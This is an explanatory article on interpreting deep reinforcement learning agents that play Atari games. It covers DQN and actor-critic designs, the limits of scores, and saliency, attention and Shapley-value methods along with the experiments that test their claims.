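# Interpreting deep reinforcement learning agents that play games

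## What does a game-playing network learn, and what would it mean to understand it?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, occasionally receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior to get more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the actions are chosen by a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behavior depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Since 2013, researchers have tested such agents mostly on games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console. The network receives the screen image and chooses joystick moves, and the reward is the change in score. Many of these agents score far above an ordinary human player, but training only sets the weights and doesn't produce a description of the strategy. Extracting one from the trained network is a separate research problem.

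### From pixels to a joystick move

This line of work started with DQN (Deep Q-Network), an agent that Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues introduced in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). Before the network receives a raw Atari frame, which is 210 pixels high and 160 wide, ordinary code converts it to grayscale, shrinks it and crops it to an 84-by-84 square around the playing area. The code then stacks that square with the previous three, because a single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving.

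The stack enters a convolutional layer. Sixteen filters, each 8 pixels square, slide across the picture in steps of 4 pixels, and each responds wherever its pattern of light and dark appears. A second layer of 32 filters does the same to the output of the first, so it can detect combinations of patterns. Its output is a 9-by-9 grid with 32 numbers in each cell. The next layer has 256 units, each connected to the whole grid, and a final layer turns their 256 numbers into one number for each available action. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) lists four actions for Breakout and 18 for Alien. The Breakout network has about 677,000 weights. About 98 percent of them connect the grid to the 256 units, whose values no longer correspond to places on the screen.

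Each of the final numbers is a Q-value, the total future reward the network predicts if the agent takes that action now and plays on as well as it can. The total is a discounted sum, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the next reward and γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 decisions away counts for about 0.37 of an immediate one. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, holds it for a few frames (usually four), and starts again with a new picture. During training it also makes some moves at random to find out what they lead to. The training algorithm compares the Q-value of the chosen action with a better-informed estimate, the reward that arrived plus γ times the best Q-value in the next state, and adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference. This procedure does not explicitly specify that the network should represent a ball, make plans or have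 reasons for its moves.

During training, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 so that they could use the same learning rate for every game. A Q-value in DQN is therefore closer to a discounted count of scoring events than to a forecast of points.

The other common design is actor-critic. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced a version called A3C, in which the same lower layers feed two outputs, the critic and the actor. The critic estimates the value of the current state, a single number for the total future reward the agent can expect if it keeps playing as it does now. The actor gives the policy, the rule that turns what an agent observes into an action. In DQN the policy is implicit (take the action with the largest Q-value), while the actor states it as a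 probability for each action. The actor first computes a raw score for each action, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0 become probabilities of about 61, 22, 8 and 8 percent. Training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than the critic's estimate and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse.

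A Q-value is a prediction of future reward, so we can compare it with the rewards that follow. Logits have no unit, and only the differences between them matter, because adding 5 to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

Researchers use the same DQN architecture for every Atari game but train it separately on each, and a network trained for one game could not play another well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes. So DQN has no general Atari strategy to describe, and an explanation of the Pong network need not apply to the Breakout network.

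### Why Atari

The common platform for this work is the Arcade Learning Environment, which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) built on an existing Atari emulator, a program that imitates the console. They chose the console because its games are varied, interesting and hard, and were made by people with no stake in the algorithms being tested. The hardware is also tiny, with 128 bytes of working memory, cartridges that typically hold 2 to 4 kilobytes of code, and a joystick and button that allow 18 distinct inputs. The emulator can save and restore the complete state of a game, so an experimenter can return to the same instant repeatedly and try something different each time.

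This smallness attracts people who want to explain agents. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, argue that an explanation can be plausible, confident and wrong, and that nobody can detect the error without independent knowledge of how the system works. We have that knowledge for simple models, but they are too easy to explain to be a good test, and we lack it for deep networks. The paper therefore uses the console itself as the system to be explained. Maier, Bayer and Krauss rebuilt it so that gradient-based explanation methods can run through it, and their copies match the reference emulator byte for byte on all 64 supported games. They know the console completely, but a network playing on it is as opaque as before. Exact knowledge of the game helps with the network only indirectly, by making exact tests possible.

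Many of those tests need a description of the screen in terms people use. An object-centric state provides one by listing objects with their positions and other properties instead of pixels. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) supplies such lists for several dozen games, giving each object a category, position, size and color. One of its two methods finds objects on the screen by color. The other reads them from the game's 128 bytes of memory. To build it, the researchers worked out what the bytes meant by tracking objects during play, correlating their positions with each byte, and changing bytes to see what moved. In eight games, agents that received only object positions played at least as well as agents that received pixels, so in those games the list holds most of what a player needs. The list does omit some things, such as the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, which counts as background.

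Delfosse and colleagues argue that such lists also help diagnose failures. When an agent with no explicit objects plays badly, an observer cannot tell whether it missed an object, mistook one for another, or detected everything and chose a bad action. A network trained on pixels may not form anything like the list internally, but anyone who explains its play in terms of "the ball" assumes that it does.

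### What a score leaves out

Raw scores differ wildly between games, so researchers rescale them:

human-normalized score = (agent's score − random play) / (human score − random play)

Scores are scaled so that random play is 0 and the human reference player is 1, or 100 percent. For Breakout, *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) lists 1.7 for random play, 31.8 for the human and 401.2 for DQN, so DQN's scaled score is (401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7), or about 13.3. In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) presented the first agent to beat the human reference by this measure on all 57 games of the usual set.

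It is easy to read too much into these scores. In Skiing, the Agent57 paper gives −17,098.1 for random play, −4,336.9 for the human and −3,272 for the best possible run, so perfect play scores only about 1.08 on this scale. That makes it hardly comparable to a 13 in Breakout. The human baseline is also modest. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) puts human world records on the same scale and finds a median of about 44, compared with about 2 for Rainbow, a strong successor to DQN.

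A good score does not show how an agent achieved it. The original Arcade Learning Environment is deterministic. Every game starts in the same state, and the same moves always lead to the same result. An agent can therefore score well without looking at the screen, by finding a good sequence of moves and repeating it. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent called the Brute that does roughly this. It stores the histories it has tried, follows the best one so far, and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one.

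Their remedy is sticky actions. On every frame, with probability 0.25, the emulator ignores the agent's new command and repeats the previous action. A command thus takes effect at once three times in four, and waits two frames or more one time in sixteen. A player who reacts to the screen barely notices, while a memorized sequence soon falls out of step with the game. Machado and colleagues report these average scores:

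| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute looks like the better player of Asterix and Space Invaders if we consider only the deterministic scores. Sticky actions have since become a common default. *Dopamine* (2018), which presents a software framework for such experiments, found that they typically lower scores but that Rainbow still outperforms DQN. Sticky actions rule out plain memorization as an explanation for a high score, but they rule out little else.

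Watching an agent play is not enough to tell what it has learned. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, trained agents to imitate an expert player in two conditions. In one, a few pixels at the top of the screen encoded the expert's most likely move, so the agent could copy it. In the other, those pixels held random values, and the agent had to use the rest of the screen. Both kinds of agent matched or beat human reference scores, and the researchers could not tell them apart by their behavior.

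The same doubt applies to some more recent agents, which learn a world model, a network that predicts the next screens, and practice inside its predictions. Winning at Pong this way doesn't show that an agent has learned how the ball moves. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) froze the world models of five such agents and trained a new policy from scratch inside each one. Pong scores run from −21 to 21. The agent called Simulus had scored 20.8, but the policy trained in its frozen model scored −11.6 in the real game. For STORM, the score fell from 18.7 to −21. In the predicted screens, balls vanished or reversed direction for no reason. These results rest on one training run per agent. The original agents may have played well because their models only had to be roughly right about situations close to their current play, and new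 experience kept correcting the models. Follow-up tests supported this explanation for some of the agents but not all.

### What an explanation could tell

"How does it play?" can mean several things. In Seaquest, for example, a submarine must pick up swimmers and surface before its air runs out. One person might want to know what the agent responds to, such as whether the air gauge affects its choice of move. Another might want to know which subtasks it goes through, such as collecting swimmers and then surfacing. A third might want the rule it follows, such as "go up when the air falls below a quarter." These answers are not interchangeable. We can know that the gauge matters without knowing the threshold or the direction of its effect, and we can divide play into collecting and surfacing without knowing what triggers the switch.

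Published taxonomies make roughly the same distinction. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) separates feature-importance explanations, which concern the immediate context of a single action, from policy-level explanations of long-term behavior, which include both subtasks and general rules. A third category covers explanations that trace behavior to training experience or to how the task is set up.

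Another choice is whether to explain the network or do without it. *TREX* (2026) uses the standard distinction between post-hoc methods, which interpret an agent after training, and intrinsic ones, which build the agent from something people can read, such as a decision tree or a short program. A post-hoc explanation keeps the strong player but may be false. A readable policy is its own description, so it cannot misreport the agent, but it may play worse, and it offers no information about any network. Distillation, which trains a simple model to imitate a network, can serve either purpose, so it matters which purpose a paper's method serves. If a distilled tree beats the original network, it succeeds as a replacement, but it is less credible as an explanation because it plays differently from the network.

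### What counts as a good explanation

Fidelity is how closely an explanation or a copy agrees with the network it describes. For a copied policy, the simplest measure is the share of situations in which both choose the same action. This average can mislead because some moments in a game matter more than others. A copy of a Pong agent that matches it on 95 percent of frames will still lose if the other 5 percent are the frames just before the ball reaches the paddle. For explanations that mark parts of the input as critical, *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual test. Researchers remove the marked parts and measure how far the agent's performance falls, then remove unmarked parts and check that it hardly changes. But removing parts of the input also produces screens unlike any in the network's training, which may cause some of the fall. Maier and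 colleagues caution that high fidelity shows only that a copy agrees with another black box, not that both choose their moves in the same way.

An explanation can be perfectly faithful and still useless to people. A decision tree with ten thousand branches might reproduce every move a network makes without helping anyone understand it. A second standard is therefore whether a person who has studied the explanation can predict what the agent will do in a situation the person has not seen before. Asking people whether they find an explanation convincing is much easier, but it doesn't measure whether they can make such predictions.

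The most demanding standard is intervention, which means deliberately changing the game or the network to test a causal claim. Suppose the claim is that a Seaquest agent surfaces because its air is low. An experimenter can save the game when the submarine turns upward, set the byte that stores the air supply to full, and resume play with everything else unchanged. Because the game draws the new screen itself, the picture has none of the smudges or blank patches that come from editing pixels. If the submarine still goes up, the claim is wrong, however well it fitted the games it was based on.

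## How does a saliency map show which parts of the screen matter?

A saliency map is a heat map over the input that shows how strongly each region affects the network's output. For the Seaquest agent, a bright patch over the air gauge would mean that the output depends on the gauge, but it would not show how.

To make a saliency map, a researcher chooses which output to watch (a Q-value, the logits or the critic's estimate), how to change the picture, and how to convert the resulting change in output into brightness. These choices determine what a bright patch means.

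### Gradients

Early work on these agents relied on calculus. The Q-value of an action is a function of all the pixels, so we can compute its derivative with respect to each pixel at the current screen s₀:

w = ∂Q(s, a)/∂s, at s = s₀

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) explain in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* that taking the derivative of the Q-value with respect to each pixel amounts to approximating the network near an input s₀ by a linear function, Q(s, a) ≈ wᵀs + b, where w contains the derivatives. If a pixel has a large entry in w, a small change to that pixel is enough to move the Q-value. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes the derivatives for all 28,224 pixels of a DQN input stack in one backward pass. Researchers often call the result a Jacobian map, after the matrix of derivatives for a function with several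 outputs.

A derivative only describes the effect of a tiny change, though. Suppose the Q-value rises with the brightness of the ball until the ball is half as bright as usual, then levels off. At normal brightness the derivative is zero, so the ball is dark on the map, even though erasing it would lower the Q-value. Greydanus and colleagues also object that the gradient may point in a direction that doesn't correspond to anything that could happen in the game. A step in that direction may change pixels all over the screen without moving the ball.

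Research on image classifiers has produced several refinements. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the picture. Grad-CAM uses the output of a convolutional layer instead of pixels. As *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes it, the method weights each filter's response by importance, adds the weighted responses and keeps only the positive part. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) still uses plain gradients, applying them to agents that play the space shooter Starpilot, with separate maps for the value and for the log-probability of an action. It also summarizes each map by the fraction of pixels below 0.1 on a normalized scale. The value maps covered large parts of the scene at every image resolution. For Impala, one of the two network designs compared, the action maps also stayed diffuse as resolution increased.

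### Blurring one patch at a time

Greydanus and colleagues replaced the tiny change with a visible one. They pick a point (i, j) on the current frame I and mix the frame with a blurred copy of itself:

Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

Here A is the whole frame after a Gaussian blur with a width of 3 pixels, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. M is a bell-shaped mask centered on (i, j) with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. If the mask peaks at 1, its weight is about 0.61 five pixels from the center and 0.14 ten pixels away, so the picture is blurry at the chosen point and almost unchanged a short distance from it. The researchers preferred this to pasting in a gray square because a square adds edges and a color that weren't in the frame, which may themselves affect the network's output. Blurring the ball in Pong smears it, so the network has less precise information about where it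 is.

The network then processes the altered frame I′, and the score for that location is half the squared change in the logits:

S_π = ½‖π_u(I) − π_u(I′)‖²

Here π_u is the list of logits, and the squared norm is the sum of the squared differences. A separate map for the critic uses ½(V(I) − V(I′))², where V is the value estimate. The paper's videos show the actor's map in blue and the critic's in red. Testing every fifth pixel in each direction on an 80-by-80 picture takes 256 runs of the network per frame instead of 6,400.

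The method is similar to using gradients, because the change in the logits approximates a derivative in one direction, from the sharp picture to the locally blurred one. Greydanus and colleagues in effect restrict the gradient to changes that make visual sense, and they suggest that this is why their maps are easier to read. But blurring a patch of plain black doesn't change it, so an empty part of the screen always scores zero, even if the agent's move depends on its being empty.

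Scoring regions by the change in logits can also mislead. Suppose an agent has three actions with logits (2, 1, 0.5), and blurring one region moves them to (3, 2, 1.5). Each logit has changed by 1, so the score is ½(1² + 1² + 1²) = 1.5. But the softmax function turns both lists into the same probabilities, about 63, 23 and 14 percent, so the map marks a region even though blurring it made no difference to the agent's behavior. If blurring another region moves the logits to (1, 2, 0.5), the most likely action switches from the first to the second, but the score is only ½(1 + 1 + 0) = 1.

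Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities did. It is hard to tell from the maps alone how much of the extra sharpness reflects shifts in the logits that don't affect the agent's behavior.

### What Greydanus and colleagues read from their maps

The researchers trained actor-critic agents on Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout until the agents far exceeded human reference scores. They then made saliency videos of 2,000-frame episodes and looked for strategies, so their findings are interpretations of those videos. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) later examined claims of this kind in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* and concluded that saliency maps are better treated as exploratory tools than as explanations.

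The Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95 percent of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. The researchers had thought from ordinary video that the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But as the ball approached, the saliency maps highlighted the agent's own paddle and very little else, not even the ball. After the shot, they highlighted the ball but not the paddles. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works because the ball and the opponent are fully predictable, and had overfitted to this opponent.

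The map might also be dark at the ball because these agents have a memory that carries information from frame to frame. The blur changes only the current frame, so if the memory already holds the ball's position and speed, blurring the ball removes little information. The map would then be dark there even if the agent depended completely on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues tested memory separately by shrinking its values by 1 percent and measuring how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. They called this result preliminary because the policy might be most sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

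In Space Invaders, the researchers wanted to know whether the agent aimed at individual aliens or just fired at dense groups. The actor's map would light up on one alien, the agent would shoot at it, and the critic's map would light up on the same alien. The researchers took this to mean that the agent was tracking a target and the critic was predicting the reward. Both maps were also often bright just above the ship, and the researchers thought the agent might use that area to determine whether the ship was protected from enemy fire or had a clear shot.

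Strong Breakout agents dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around behind it and scores quickly. In one game, the critic's map was fairly inactive at one point, but 20 frames later it was bright on the far left of the wall, and it stayed bright there for the next 70 frames. The researchers had expected likely tunnel sites to become bright early in the game and stay bright. They describe the agent as entering a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. This goes a little beyond the evidence, because an abrupt change in what the reward prediction depended on doesn't by itself show that the actor had switched to a different plan.

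The maps were perhaps most useful with weak agents. In Ms. Pac-Man, where the agents never reached human scores, the maps of several partly trained agents were bright along the corridors but dark on Pac-Man and the ghosts. The researchers suggested that these agents inferred Pac-Man's position from the corridors, which look different once the dots are eaten. Because the maps were dark on the ghosts, the researchers checked the rewards and found that the agent received a reward of zero when a ghost caught it.

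The method also passed a test with a known answer. In the experiment where some agents could copy an expert's move from a few hint pixels, the maps clearly distinguished those agents from the others, even though their behavior had not.

### Masking whole objects

A bright smudge in the middle of a maze leaves the viewer to guess whether the ghost, the cherry or the wall is responsible. Iyer and colleagues avoid this by removing one object at a time. Their program finds objects by template matching, which means sliding a small picture of each object across the screen and looking for a match. It then paints over one object in the background color and compares the Q-values of the chosen action:

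w = Q(s, a) − Q(s_o, a)

where s_o is the screen without the object. Suppose that moving right has a Q-value of 5. If the Q-value falls to 4.2 when the cherry disappears, the cherry scores +0.8 and counts as a "good" object. If it rises to 5.6 when a ghost disappears, the ghost scores −0.6 and counts as "bad." The blur score discards this sign when it squares the difference. The method costs two runs of the network per object, by the paper's count, so it is cheap on a screen with a dozen objects, but somebody has to supply the templates.

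An object can raise or lower the value of the chosen action without affecting which action the agent chooses. If a ghost lowers the value of every direction by the same large amount, it gets a large negative score, even though the agent would have gone right without it. The same happens in the earlier example if we treat the three numbers as Q-values. Removing the object raises the chosen action's value from 2 to 3, so the object scores −1, but the ranking of the actions doesn't change.

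### Scoring only the chosen action

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) starts from this problem. Its main example is a position in which the chess program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap the black queen and a rook. White's queen plays no part in the tactic, but removing it makes White's position much worse, so both the blur score and the object score mark it as important. Removing a black pawn causes a different problem, because it makes another move more attractive without affecting the value of the bishop move.

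Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), has a term for each problem. The first term measures how specific the effect is to the chosen action â. It applies the softmax function to the Q-values, which gives each action a share P, and takes the drop in the chosen action's share when a feature disappears:

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

The second term concerns relevance. It sets the chosen action aside, applies softmax to the remaining actions only, and compares the shares before and after with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a measure of how much two distributions differ that is 0 when they are identical. A large D means that the change has reshuffled the other actions, so the method converts it into a number K that shrinks as D grows. The saliency S is the harmonic mean of the two terms, which is small whenever either of them is small:

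K = 1/(1 + D)

S = 2KΔp/(K + Δp)

When (2, 1, 0.5) becomes (3, 2, 1.5), the chosen action's share stays at 63 percent, so Δp = 0. The other two actions keep their proportions, so D = 0 and K = 1. Therefore S = 2 × 1 × 0/(1 + 0) = 0, while the blur score is 1.5. The table shows two other changes from the same starting point.

| Numbers after the change | Blur score | Δp | K | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
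| (3, 2, 1.5) | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 2, 0.5) | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| (2, 1, 2.5) | 2.0 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |

The last row resembles the black pawn case. The chosen action's value stays at 2, while a different action becomes attractive. SARFA is supposed to give such features a low score, but here the relevance term only lowers the score from 0.46 to 0.42, because the divergence can't get very large with just two other actions. It can get larger in chess, which has dozens of legal moves.

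Part of SARFA's advantage in the first row comes simply from using softmax. Puri and colleagues restate the blur score with action probabilities in place of logits, and that version would also give 0. It would still add up the changes for all actions, whereas SARFA concentrates on one. Softmax also makes the map depend on the scale of the Q-values, so multiplying every Q-value by ten changes the map even though the agent's choices stay the same.

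To compare the methods systematically, Puri and colleagues asked three strong players to mark the pieces that mattered in each of 100 chess puzzles, and took the majority view. SARFA matched the experts better than the blur and object scores did, and the harmonic mean worked better than either term alone. This is evidence that the maps pick out what good players consider important, but Stockfish may have found its move in a different way, since it searches through enormous numbers of continuations. The Atari comparison consisted of example frames from Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders, where SARFA's maps were more focused.

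Puri and colleagues list some limits that apply to most methods that work by removing or changing features. These methods can't show the importance of an empty square, because it has nothing to remove. Some removals create impossible situations, such as Pong without a paddle. Changing one feature at a time also misses features that only matter in combination.

### Building attention into the agent

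A designer can build a network that has to select what it reads from the screen, instead of probing a finished network. Mott, Zoran and colleagues did this in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019).

1. A convolutional network with a memory turns the screen into a grid of 27 by 20 cells. Each cell has 8 numbers called keys, which serve for matching, and 120 called values, which carry content. A fixed code of 64 further numbers, attached to both, identifies the cell's position.
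2. A second memory network, which chooses the actions, issues four queries based on its state at the previous step. Each query is a list of 72 numbers, one for every number in a cell's key and position code.
3. For each query, the agent multiplies the query and the key number by number and adds up the products, which gives each cell a raw score. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 across the 540 cells. These weights are the attention map.
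4. The agent multiplies each cell's content by its weight and adds everything up, which leaves one short list of numbers per query. The action-choosing network receives these four answers, along with the queries, its last action and the last reward, but never the grid itself.

A query has one part that matches content and another that matches position, so it can select ghosts anywhere on the screen or whatever is directly in front of the player's car. Mott and colleagues found queries of both kinds, and some that combined the two.

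The weights tended to fall on the player, the enemies and the score. In Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, they also fell along possible paths ahead of the player. The researchers also describe "tripwires," places where the weights stay high until something crosses them. In Space Invaders, two tripwires followed the ship, one on each side, and when a bullet crossed one, the agent moved the other way. A blur map could hardly show a tripwire in empty black space, because blurring that space changes almost nothing.

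To check whether the weights were related to the agent's actions, the researchers pasted a fish into the Seaquest screen at a time and place where none ever appears. The weights moved to the fish, and the agent approached it, fired and turned away. Because the fish was only in the image and not in the game, the shot had no effect, and the agent turned back and fired again. In another test, the researchers set every weight below a tenth of the largest to zero, and scores in four games did not drop, so the dim areas of the map contribute little.

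Across 57 games, the agent with the attention step had a median human-normalized score of 407 percent, compared with 285 percent for a network without it. Results varied a lot between games, however, and in Battle Zone the attention agent scored 2 percent while the plain network scored 152 percent.

An attention map shows which cells the agent reads from. Each cell summarizes a patch of the screen and, because the first network has a memory, some of what happened nearby in earlier frames, so it doesn't correspond to a fixed set of pixels. The map also describes an agent built with attention, and an ordinary agent may use different parts of the screen. When Mott and colleagues made blur maps of both agents in Ms. Pac-Man, the policy maps looked broadly alike, but the plain network's value estimate depended mostly on the score display, while the attention agent's depended mostly on the path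 ahead.

Nikulin and colleagues also built saliency into an agent in 2019 and, according to Maier and colleagues, validated it against human eye-tracking. Agreement with human gaze is reassuring, but it is only indirect evidence of what the network computes.

### Dividing the credit among features

Suppose a game shows the remaining air twice, on a gauge and as a number. If the network can use either, blurring only one changes nothing, so both stay dark on the map. Shapley values, which cooperative game theory uses to divide a joint payoff among players, address this problem. In a parliament where parties A and B have 49 seats each and party C has 2, any two parties can pass a law and none can do so alone, so each party's Shapley value is one third.

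For an agent, the players are the features of the state. Let F be the set of all features and v(C) the output when only the features in the set C are known. The credit for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (|F| − |C| − 1)! / |F|!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

where the sum runs over every set C that leaves out i, and |C| is the number of features in C. This is the same as revealing the features in random order, recording how much the output changes when feature i appears, and averaging over all the orders. The two air displays would get half the credit each.

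Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, point out that earlier work often left it unclear what v was. They separate three possibilities:

- Behavior: v is the probability of an action. For unknown features, the method averages the policy over the states the agent actually visits that match the known ones.
- Outcomes: v is the reward the agent would really collect if it had to act on partial information whenever it was in this state, and played normally elsewhere.
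- Predictions: v is an estimate of future reward, and nothing about the agent's behavior changes.

Their running example is a self-driving car that passes two road signs, each showing an arrow and a distance. The first reads "right, 10 miles" and the second "left, 2 miles." Each move costs 1 point and arrival earns 10. At the first junction both roads are equally long, while at the second a wrong turn ends the trip. The arrow and the distance receive equal credit throughout:

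| Credit to each feature | Behavior (turn taken) | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sign | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second sign | +0.25 | +2.5 | +0.25 |

So the first sign affects the turn but not the result, and it lowers the forecast because it indicates that the car is still far away. A game of tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent gives the opposite pattern. A perfect agent always draws, so the forecast is the same in every position and no square gets credit for the forecast. But the opponent's two marks in a row get a lot of credit for the outcome, because the agent must see them to block. By this classification, the red critic maps of Greydanus and colleagues concern predictions and the blue actor maps concern behavior, but neither shows which parts of the screen the agent needs in order to score.

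In the table, the distance gets half the credit for the car's behavior, even though the car simply follows the arrows. This happens because "10 miles" always comes with a right arrow in the states this car visits, so anyone who knows the distance can predict the turn. An alternative is to fill in unknown features with values from unrelated states. A feature that the policy ignores then gets no credit, but the method also has to query the policy about signs that don't exist, such as a right arrow with 2 miles. Beechey and colleagues prefer the table's method, arguing that a policy's response to an impossible state has no clear meaning. Their choice is reasonable for finding out which information predicts the agent's moves, but it can give the wrong answer about which information the network uses. The two could easily differ in Atari, where a good player's paddle is usually close to the ball's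 path. They also caution that Shapley values don't reveal causal mechanisms or an agent's internal reasoning.

Computing exact Shapley values requires a sum over every subset of features, and 16 features have 65,536 subsets. The largest exact example in the paper is a 4-by-4 Minesweeper board, and a screen has far too many pixels for this method. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to predict the values instead. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. Training also converged in a version with 36 features and at least 2.8 × 10¹¹ states, but the exact values can't be computed for that version, so the networks may have converged on wrong answers.

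Explaining an Atari agent requires a shorter list of features than the pixels on its screen. *ReShap* (2026) computes SHAP values, a common approximation to Shapley values, for agents that play Ms. Pac-Man and ranks the features by their average absolute value, as a step toward building readable policies. The absolute value matters because a feature's signed credit for behavior averages exactly zero over the states an agent visits, as Beechey and colleagues prove. One of the agents in *ReShap* used a single action throughout the recorded play, so no feature could get credit for changing its action, and all its features scored close to zero.

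### Following the maps through training

The readings of Pong and Breakout above all came from people watching videos. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) uses a calculation instead. It starts from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output score backward, layer by layer, to the pixels. Each unit divides its share of the score among the units that fed it, and the total stays the same throughout. The share that reaches a pixel is that pixel's relevance. After a person has named and labeled the objects on the screen, the researchers add up the relevance of all the pixels that belong to the ball, the paddle, the bricks or the score display, and average over 50 fixed frames. This gives one number per object, which they can track throughout training. Because the frames never change, a change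 in the numbers must come from the network's weights and not from the size or color of the objects.

They applied this to four training algorithms with identical network architectures, training ten agents with each. In Breakout, all four kinds of agent shifted early from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle, before their scores had noticeably improved. In DQN and its variant QR-DQN, the bricks' share later rose again to about 60 percent, while in two actor-critic methods, A2C and PPO, it stayed around 20 percent. QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all reached scores of about 400, so the difference would not have been visible from the scores alone. The difference mattered when the researchers recolored the bricks, which ruined the DQN and QR-DQN agents' play but barely affected the others. Gradient, SmoothGrad and blur-based maps gave the same overall results.

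A second experiment used a custom version of Pong with an extra ball that earned no reward. The trained agents' output still depended partly on that ball, and in trials where they could hit only one of the two balls, they sometimes went for the unrewarded one.

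## Do saliency maps show the real reasons for an action?

Checking a saliency map requires some independent knowledge of what the network depends on. Greydanus and colleagues had this knowledge because they added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen, from which some agents could copy an expert's move. These agents' play did not reveal the copying, but their blur maps were bright on the hint pixels in all three games, and in some frames on the ball as well.

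This is good evidence that a map can show a feature the network uses and can expose an agent that scores well for the wrong reason. But the case is easy because the hint sits apart from the rest of the screen and has only one possible use, so knowing that the agent depends on it is enough to know how. A bright patch on the ball in Breakout could fit many different rules for choosing an action. Maier and colleagues point out that the hint was the only case in which the researchers verified their maps, and that the researchers had inserted it themselves.

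### Few claims had been tested

Researchers soon used saliency maps to support much more ambitious claims. Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers that cited the main saliency methods and found 46 claims about agents' behavior in 11 of them. Of the 46 claims, 21 relied on gradient maps, 11 on blur maps, 9 on attention maps and 5 on object maps. In all 46, researchers took the bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behavior. Only 3 came with further experimental evidence. Greydanus and colleagues made eight of the claims, including the ones about the Pong kill shot and the Breakout "tunneling mode," all without further experimental evidence.

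The three exceptions show that a test can be simple. Two came from Annasamy and Sycara (2019), whose maps suggested that their Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorized positions. They added a pellet right beside a path the agent had followed in training, and the agent left the pellet and made its usual moves. In Space Invaders, they inverted the triangular formation of enemy ships, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. The third came from Rupprecht and colleagues (2018), who generated Seaquest screens to which their agent assigned high Q-values. They found low air in the screens for every action, not just for going up, and took this to mean that the agent hadn't learned why it should surface. When they let it play, it died mostly of suffocation.

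Another Seaquest claim in the survey had no such support. Nikulin and colleagues (2019) reported that their agent's attention focused on the air gauge as the air ran out, and that the submarine reacted by rising, but they did not refill the air to see whether the submarine would still rise.

Some claims were too vague to test. One was that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation would show that there had been no misunderstanding. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed form:

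{objects X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behavior B}

For Breakout, this becomes "the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, which results in it moving the paddle to hit the ball toward that region." An experimenter can test the claim in this form by moving the tunnel. If the agent recognizes tunnels in general, the bright patch on the saliency map should move too.

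### Why a blurred frame is a doubtful test

Saliency methods differ from this kind of experiment because they change the picture after the game program has drawn it. The program first updates its state, such as the ball's position and speed, and then draws the screen from that state. The ball in Breakout always has sharp edges, so no state of the game produces the smeared ball that blurring creates. Such pictures never appeared in training, so nothing determined how the network should respond to them. A large change in its output could mean that it relies on the ball's position, or only that it responds erratically to smears.

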